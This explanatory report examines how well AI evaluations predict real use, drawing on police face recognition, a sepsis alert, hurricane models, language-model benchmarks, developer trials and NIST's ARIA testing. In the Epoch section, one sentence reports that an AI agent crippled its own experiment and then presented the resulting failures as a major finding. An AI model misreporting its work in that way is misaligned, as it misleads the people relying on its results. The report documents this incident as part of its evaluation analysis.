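British police search about 19 million custody photos for people who appear in security footage, phone videos or doorbell recordings. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from Cognitec, a German company. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the version that the police were using.

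The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies and the rest police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 photos. When the person was in the database, the software put the right photo first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. That figure comes from searches with no threshold, which would also return candidates for every person who wasn't in the database. Adding a threshold gave these results:

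| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The false positive columns give the share of searches that returned a match when the person was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened 100 times as often for Asian subjects as for white subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The sample contained only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points, but chance can't explain a gap that large.

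At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it found only 87% of the Black subjects who were in the database, compared with 91% of the white subjects and 98% of the Asian subjects. A police force can therefore change the size and kind of the disparity by changing the threshold.

The differences in false positives at 0.85 were too small for the laboratory to call statistically significant. They could still matter in use because the national database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If comparisons were independent and the mix of people stayed the same, a false positive rate of 0.2% in searches of 180,000 photos would rise to about 19% in searches of 19 million.

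Similar caution applies to Corsight's live face recognition system, which the laboratory tested with the same volunteers' photos. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant demographic differences at two of three thresholds. That result covers watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 photos, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the system treats demographic groups equally.

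### What happened when police changed the threshold

The Home Office says that when a person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. This figure comes from the laboratory's photos, which were mostly sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while security footage is often much worse.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used police documents to show the effects of a higher threshold. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered the threshold raised. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

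In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would have lost only 8% of the correct matches, but police searches that returned potential matches fell by three quarters. Perhaps most of the lost candidates were the wrong people, or perhaps poor footage gives even correct matches low scores. The two police percentages don't show which explanation is right because they include both correct and incorrect candidates. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold, so outsiders don't know which row of the laboratory's results is closest to current practice.

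The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or about 2%. Some of those searches used a separate database of child abuse images. The 2% measures how often a search helped police, so it doesn't contradict the laboratory's 99.91%, which comes from searches for people known to be in the database. In a real investigation, the suspect may never have been arrested and so may not be in the database. The software's accuracy can't be calculated from the Scottish results because nobody can tell a correct "no match" from a miss.

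### A wrongful arrest

On January 8, 2026 (Doughty Street Chambers, *Automated facial recognition software*), police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Face recognition software from Cognitec had matched his custody photo to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. His photo was in the database only because he had been wrongly arrested in 2021. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage had none and looked about ten years younger.

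Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that bias in the software may have played a part. The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says it relied on the officers' own visual comparison after the match. Police rules require both a trained operator and an investigating officer to check every potential match, and to look for other evidence before acting on it.

The officers could have learned from the laboratory's results, published the month before, that searches for Asian suspects were much more likely to return an innocent person. No test of the software alone could have measured how well they would check the result, and the laboratory expressly left operators out of its study. Checking is hard because software that searches 19 million photos picks out the people who most resemble the suspect, so an officer has to look for differences between two faces already selected for similarity.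 The Bipartisan Policy Center cites research suggesting that a match can bias the person reviewing it, and that telling reviewers about the software's errors can reduce this effect.

A single arrest can't show how often such errors happen. According to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That could mean the officers' checks usually work, or that forces seldom trace and report their mistakes.

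The age of the software may also have contributed. Biometric Update found that the police were running version 5.5 when Cognitec was selling version 5.9, which the company says is more accurate and much less biased. Even an excellent test result for version 5.9 would have been little evidence of how well version 5.5 worked. The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from IDEMIA, which it says can run at settings without significant demographic differences.

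### An alert for sepsis

In medicine, a well-known gap appeared in software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US company that sells medical record systems, built a model that gives hospital patients a risk score and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic's documents reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC measures how well the score separates patients with sepsis from those without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

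Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
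| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had already spotted many of the patients it flagged, which further reduced its practical benefit. Only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics.

Part of the gap arose because Epic had relied partly on billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Timing also mattered. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and antibiotics, and these orders enter the records that the model uses. A model can then score well by using data that reflect a doctor's existing suspicion.

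Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which covered about 77,000 Michigan hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted its scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, leaving only those that could have told a doctor something new, the model did about as well as chance.

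STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and begun advising hospitals to train the software on their own patients' data before using it. Both Michigan studies used data from the original version, so the error rates they found don't apply to the revised one. A hospital that follows Epic's advice also has its own version of the model, and tests done elsewhere can't establish how accurate that version is.

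### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy held up much better in hurricane forecasting. The National Hurricane Center in Miami issues official forecasts of a storm's path and its strongest winds. Its forecasters consult many computer models, including an AI model from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

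Results from the 2025 season support the claim that DeepMind's model is unusually good. The National Hurricane Center found that its track forecasts were better than their five-year averages at every range and generally beat most other models. DeepMind's model did slightly better than these official forecasts at short range. TechSpot reported a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, covering 13 storms. DeepMind's five-day forecasts were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US government's main global model.

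A model that forecasts a hurricane's track well may still forecast its intensity poorly, so track scores alone can mislead a buyer. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports that an AI model from the European weather center also beat the official track forecasts in 2025. But its intensity forecasts were essentially no better than a simple baseline drawn from past storms.

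Raw errors also depend on how hard the storms are to predict. Official intensity errors in 2025 were larger than their five-year average, partly because many storms strengthened very quickly, yet skill stayed close to its record high. Comparing models on the same storms removes much of this problem, just as comparing language models on the same questions does.

DeepMind's model kept its lead the following year. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through September 6, the model had smaller track errors than every other public model and the official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. A lead in two successive seasons is less likely to be luck than a lead in one. But each season has few storms, and forecasts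 for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so hundreds of forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

The official forecasts aren't fully independent of DeepMind's model, because forecasters can see its output when they write them. The National Weather Service says that the center tested new AI tools before using them for operational decisions in 2025, then brought them into its work as forecasters gained experience. When the official forecasts and DeepMind's are about equally accurate, the forecasters may have added little, or they may have followed the model when it was right. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, rate DeepMind's track forecasts as equal to or slightly better than the official ones. The season's averages can't show how accurate the center's forecasts would have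 been without the model.

### Why forecasts are easier to check

Hurricane forecasts can be checked within days. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* describes how Britain's weather service scores its predictions at 12-hour intervals up to seven days ahead, using the positions that regional storm centers report. More carefully reviewed positions follow later. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin's *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (2025) describes an annual process in which National Hurricane Center staff reexamine every storm and grade both the official forecasts and the models. The grading covers ordinary forecasts as well as memorable ones. These checks would soon show if a new version of a model had become less accurate.

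Storm forecasts are easier to score than a hospital's sepsis alerts, partly because a forecast has no effect on where the storm goes. A correct sepsis alert may lead to treatment that prevents the sepsis, and the alert then looks like a false alarm. Police using face recognition may discover a false match when a suspect proves an alibi, but they seldom learn that a search failed to find someone who was in the database.

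The hurricane scores also applied to real use because they measured the product that forecasters used, on the storms they had to predict, with only the information available at the time. NIST's departure simulation used real border photos, so its error rates are informative about matching, but it left out the cameras and the gate. The British laboratory tested the right version of the police software, and its warning about false positives applies to actual searches, although poorer photos and a database 100 times larger make the exact rates unreliable. Epic's figures were a poor guide to real use because they included correct predictions made after doctors had already begun to act.

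## Whether language model benchmarks predict results in real use

A sepsis alert does one task, so a hospital can check the vendor's accuracy figure against its own records. People use language models for thousands of tasks, and few users keep the records needed for such a check. Buyers therefore rely on benchmark scores, from which they may draw three conclusions. The evidence is strong for the first, that the scores predict how a model will do on other benchmarks. It is mixed for the second, that they rank models correctly for real work. It is weak for the third, that they show how often a model will succeed, so that a model scoring 80% would complete about 80% of a company's tasks.

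### Predicting one benchmark from others

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used this pattern to predict scores that nobody has published. The two Microsoft researchers collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23.3% of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest. In simplified form, it works as follows:

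1. It converts each score p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), called the logit. A score of 50% becomes 0, and higher scores become positive numbers with no upper limit.
2. It gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights. The predicted logit is the model's first number times the first weight, plus its second number times the second weight.
3. It holds the models' numbers fixed while it finds the weights that best fit the known scores, then holds the weights fixed while it finds the best numbers, and repeats.

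Suppose a model's numbers are 2 and 1. On a benchmark with weights of 1 and 0.5, the predicted logit is 2.5, which means a score of 92%. On a benchmark with weights of 0.5 and −1, it is 0, which means 50%.

When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores. Scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's results with a median error of 3.93 points. For 27 newly released models, the method had a median error of 4.83 points using only data from before each model's release and five of the model's own scores.

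These errors are small enough to help a developer decide whether an expensive test is worth running, but too large to tell leading models apart, whose scores often differ by two or three points. The underlying scores are also inconsistent, because they mix developers' own figures with those of outside testers. The researchers note that different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points.

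In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. That percentage depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a general factor makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and everything specific to one benchmark adds a standard deviation of 5 points. The general factor then explains 15² ÷ (15² + 5²), or 90%, of the total variation. For a buyer choosing between leading models, whose general level might vary by only 3 points, it would explain 3² ÷ (3² + 5²), or 26%.

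Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a single number per model. Their formula has the same shape as the one in NIST's mixed models, but applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The researchers estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4o's at 1.77. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.15 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 73% for GPT-5 and 32% for GPT-4o.

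They fitted the scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, then compared it with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than guessing the average. Combining benchmarks therefore improved the predictions, but time horizons also come from test tasks, so the result is further evidence that tests predict other tests.

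The scale's errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The reverse was true of Google's Gemini models. A single number can't represent these differences, which matter to a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work.

### Guessing scores from a model's name

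If scores follow such a regular pattern, someone who knows the models may be able to guess many of the scores. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to do this. They gave it each system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions, but no results from the benchmark. On seven benchmarks, each with at least 25 systems, its estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences in the systems' actual scores.

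That share does not reflect errors in the overall level. If Claude guessed 80%, 70% and 60% for three systems whose true scores were 50%, 40% and 30%, its guesses would explain 100% of the differences between the systems, even though each guess was 30 points too high.

All seven benchmarks were released before Claude's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, so Claude may have seen their results in training. The researchers' tests couldn't rule this out. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than a rule that ranked newer systems higher (90% interval −1 to +6 points).

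Published results on other benchmarks were more useful than guesses. For systems released after the cutoff, they put 83% of pairs in the right order. But benchmark data don't always follow a pattern as simple as the one in BenchPress. When Shan and colleagues fitted two general factors to their own, sparser data, the factors explained only 22% of the differences between systems.

A system's general level also doesn't show which questions it will miss. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems. Its ratings of question difficulty explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions.

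### Ranking models for real work

Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can grade, which excludes much of what people do at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks that covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research project design. Six models each received about the same background information as a new employee would, along with a workspace and Google account of their own. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

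In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 results, with work that met 65% of the criteria on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models.

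A job can require a model to meet every criterion. If a job has ten criteria and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. With a 90% chance on each, it will meet all ten about 35% of the time.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks in November. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method to combine many benchmarks.

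Models with much higher benchmark scores also did better on Epoch's work. In October, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leading closed models handled best. Small differences in scores are harder to check. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two roughly tied on Epoch's tasks, and 11 tasks with one attempt each are too few to show which model is better.

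The right ranking to use also depends on the work. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on Epoch's software index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on professional tasks but also did badly at software engineering. A software company would have done better to look at the software scores than at the overall ranking.

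GDPx's makers worked with 14 specialist partners to develop its 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They chose fields where they expect the most capable models to have the greatest effect, and left out others such as government and real estate. They say OpenAI instead chose the fields for its GDPval benchmark by their share of the economy. Both approaches are reasonable, but the model that scores highest could differ between them.

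Tests made up of short questions may also miss differences that appear over a full day's work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. On Humanity's First Exam, the Google researchers' set of easy questions, Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Fable 5.2, answering 95.6% correctly on a single try compared with 93.4%. Simulated workdays are still a benchmark, but they require a model to keep following an organization's rules as its tasks change, which separate questions don't.

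Some users disagree with the rankings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *AI #197* (2026) that he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks below GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's index. He judged Astra to be more intelligent but less useful in many ways. One person's preference is weak evidence about a model, though it may be a good guide to which model suits that person's own work.

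### Medical advice from a chatbot

A buyer who has picked the best model still needs to know how often it will succeed, which depends partly on the people who use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford report a randomized trial that measured this with 1,298 people. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

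| | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms when they described the case. In other conversations, the model mentioned a correct condition but the person didn't include it in the final answer. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

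All three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their answers more clearly, so the trial's percentages may not apply to them. But a higher score on complete written cases wouldn't show that they do these things better, because such a test doesn't include a conversation with a person.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Models also had high scores on programming benchmarks before researchers ran careful trials of their effect on programmers. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran one such trial between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had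 strict standards for new contributions.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours on average. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. This order stopped developers from splitting work into smaller tasks to look more productive. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

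Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning researchers had predicted 38%.

Earlier experiments had found large time savings on artificial tasks. In one, programmers who used AI finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a basic web server that passed automatic tests. Becker and colleagues point out that such a task is unlike most programming work and probably resembles much of the models' training data. They also warn against applying their own result too widely, since less experienced programmers or people new to a project might gain more from AI.

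The trial is a better test of whether AI helps in this setting than of any benchmark's accuracy, because it doesn't directly measure how often a model succeeds. A developer may lose time checking a correct answer, or save time using part of a wrong one.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published these results in February, with negative figures meaning that AI saved time:

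| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second experiment include zero, and the true savings were probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept the restriction.

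Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for 50 of them and make no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves 30 of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 14%.

METR considers it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. In May, METR (2026) followed up with a survey that asked people how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work around March 2026. METR acknowledges that people have difficulty answering such questions accurately, as the developers in its first trial did.

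Companies now report much heavier use of AI than either experiment covered. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites Google's chief executive as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain no human-written code. These figures show that agents often do usable work, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

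The review also cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that collects data on software teams. Individual developers' gains persisted into May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. There was no randomized control group, so AI may not be the only cause. Still, a company that measured only how fast its programmers wrote code would have missed these increases.

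### Passing tests and being fit to merge

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts a task as solved if the model's code passes automated tests. In a real project, maintainers also decide whether to merge the change into the project's code. In another study, METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Four maintainers from three projects on the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that the researchers mixed in human-written changes without telling the reviewers which were which, which let the researchers adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes that the projects had already merged, and 35% of an AI agent's changes, the agent's adjusted rate would be 35 ÷ 70, or 50%.

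On average, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news service for programmers. Reviewers rejected changes for poor code quality and for breaking other parts of the program. Some changes passed the tests without properly fixing the original problem.

The agents had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a limit on what the agents can do. A company that lets agents respond to review comments might merge many more of their changes. The agents in the study used models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could also be lower.

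Automated tests can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working code. According to OpenAI, this happened because programmers wrote the original task descriptions and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, and each test checked one particular fix. Strict tests can therefore lower a benchmark score, while their failure to check code quality can raise it. In its comparison, METR found that scores were too high overall for the agents it studied.

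### How far the criticism goes

Some critics believe these failures are a general problem with benchmarks. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases from fields such as education, health care, software and law, and identified three causes. First, testers measure something convenient instead of what people need, such as whether code passes tests instead of whether it is secure. Second, they measure performance at the time of the test and miss later effects, such as programmers losing skills. Third, averages hide poor results for particular groups.

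Their alternative is to measure how much a system changes what a person can do. Suppose students complete 90% of their exercises with an AI tutor, but the share they can solve without help falls from 60% before the course to 55% after it. The usual measure would be 90%, while theirs would be a loss of 5 points.

The 28 cases show that high scores can mislead in many fields, but not how often this happens, because the paper uses every case as an example of failure. Several are also poor evidence about current language models because they involve older kinds of software, such as Epic's sepsis model and COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

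The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts, similarly warned that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose AI system will be in practice. Theory offers little help in making such predictions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that predictions about modern AI usually hold only in settings close to those researchers have already studied.

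A benchmark can still show that models are improving when its scores overstate how useful the models are. If maintainers would always merge half of the code changes that pass the tests, then when the benchmark score rose from 40% to 60%, the share of usable changes would rise from 20% to 30%.

Some evidence suggests such improvement in practice. METR's estimates moved from a slowdown toward a speedup as the tools got better, although the experiments aren't strictly comparable. At Epoch, models failed every task in an early informal test. By October 2026, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from its evaluation and partly automated the work. Dropping it also lowers the average score, because the remaining tasks are all ones that models still fail.

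However, the gap between benchmark scores and real work may change over time. METR found signs that the share of changes fit to merge was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, though daily.dev describes this as one of the study's weaker findings. Developers who train models to pass tests could widen the gap further.

Equal gains on a benchmark can also have very different effects in use. For a task with ten criteria, raising the chance of meeting each one from 65% to 80% increases the share of work that meets all ten from about 1% to 11%. Raising it another 15 points, to 95%, increases that share to about 60%.

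## Testing with users and monitoring after release

The Oxford trial of medical chatbots found failures that appeared only when people used the models. NIST has built its own test involving people and has drafted guidance to help other organizations design theirs. But any test measures a system at one moment, so operators have to keep checking their systems after release.

### The ARIA pilot

Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is a NIST research program that studies AI applications together with the people who use them. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) argues that tests against an answer key can miss harms and other effects that arise in use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organizations submitted seven applications.

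Each application was a chatbot that performed one or more of three harmless tasks, which stood in for more serious ones. A TV guide had to avoid plot spoilers, just as other systems must protect private information. A meal planner had to respect dietary restrictions, and a travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods. NIST counted a guardrail violation when a chatbot gave out prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so a chatbot that refused every request would also have failed.

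NIST tested the applications at three levels:

1. In model testing, an engineer sent a fixed list of prompts. The meal planner got eight, which asked for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy, and "the more raw, the better".
2. In red teaming, people deliberately tried to provoke failures, for instance by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
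3. In field testing, people used the chatbots for plans of their own and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. They then rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and said whether they would take the trip or cook the meal.

Trained annotators also read the conversations and answered set questions about them. Seven people made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations (NIST, 2025). *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51 red teamers and 19 field testers gave their own views. In 2024, NIST had envisioned field tests with perhaps several thousand people.

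The annotators recorded a guardrail violation in 185 judgments and none in 445, and reached no verdict in another 334. NIST separately lists a smaller set of 267 judgments, with 49 violations. These counts don't measure how often ordinary users would see a violation, because many of the conversations came from people trying to cause one.

### How CoRIx combines the results

NIST combined the answers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which takes the form of a measurement tree. Each score in the tree summarizes the scores below it, so a reader can trace the overall figure back to single questions. All scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. NIST published three examples:

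| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's score works as follows:

1. For the scripted prompts, annotators' scores on five questions ranged from 4.24 for outdated information to 9.00 for basic functionality. Their mean is 6.30.
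2. For red teaming, the mean of the annotators' score (3.74) and the red teamers' own (3.05) is 3.39.
3. For field testing, the annotators' score was 3.56. The users' score was 2.03, the median of their answers to five questions. The mean of the two is 2.80.
4. The overall score is the highest of the three, 6.30.

The meal planner looks risky because of its responses to eight scripted prompts, although the people who used it were fairly satisfied. Its score would have been 4.16 if it were the mean of the three levels instead of the maximum. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the mismatch between the prompt results and users' satisfaction: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the chatbot may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use.

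Users and annotators also disagreed about the TV guide. Users' answers about spoilers gave the lowest possible risk score, 0.0, while the annotators' score for guardrail violations in field testing was 3.26. One possible reason is that people who haven't seen a series don't always recognize a spoiler. Across the three applications, annotators often marked unnatural dialogue and superfluous information, problems that an ordinary accuracy test would not record.

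NIST acknowledges that CoRIx doesn't weight its questions by importance, so outdated information counts as much as a guardrail violation. If guardrail violations made up half of the TV guide's model testing score, that score would rise from 2.29 to 3.31. NIST also acknowledges that it didn't match the questions to the quality it wanted to measure until testing had finished.

CoRIx also doesn't carry uncertainty through the tree. A score based on a handful of conversations counts the same as one based on hundreds, and the overall score has no confidence interval. Readers can't use the scores to rank the applications, both for this reason and because each published score is for a different application and a different task.

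ARIA issues no certificates, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST tests only the systems that owners submit and lets owners keep their names out of the results (NIST, 2024), so a buyer may not be able to find a particular product. According to its *ARIA Design Document*, NIST plans to release anonymized conversations, which would let outsiders check the annotations. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for organizations that want to run similar tests.

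### Starting from an organization's goals

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced on August 7, sets out a four-stage method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that starts from an organization's goals. A system goes through several Events, which are used with measuring Tools to produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure.

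The housing office might start with the goal that every tenant who complains gets a useful reply within two days. One Event could be running the software on old emails, and another could be a month in which clerks use it. The Tools could include an answer key, a clock and a survey of tenants, and the Blocks could cover missed complaints, delays and satisfaction. An accuracy test would cover only missed complaints and wrongly flagged emails.

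Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes this order as a defense against checklists, which can show that an organization completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. However, two offices with different goals will build different assessments, so comparing their results won't show which has the better software.

### Measuring uplift

ARIA's questionnaires record what people thought of a chatbot, but someone can be pleased with a wrong answer. An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Researchers use such studies in education and office work, and to find out whether AI would help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. NIST's center for frontier AI published a draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24 and will take comments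 until February 22.

Suppose clerks answer 70% of tenants' legal questions correctly on their own and 78% with a chatbot that gets 90% right when tested alone. The chatbot's score on an accuracy test would be 90%, but the uplift from clerks using it is 8 percentage points.

Detecting a small uplift takes many people. If each person answers one question, a study needs about 470 people with the chatbot and 470 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study the size of ARIA's field testing, which had 19 people, would probably miss it.

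*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adopts four standard questions about a trial: whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether AI caused the difference, whether the task measures the intended skill, and whether the result holds elsewhere. It also requires that others can repeat and verify the work. The result also depends on the comparison group. An 8-point gain for clerks using AI over clerks with no help could disappear if the second group had a good search engine.

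### Why a test result expires

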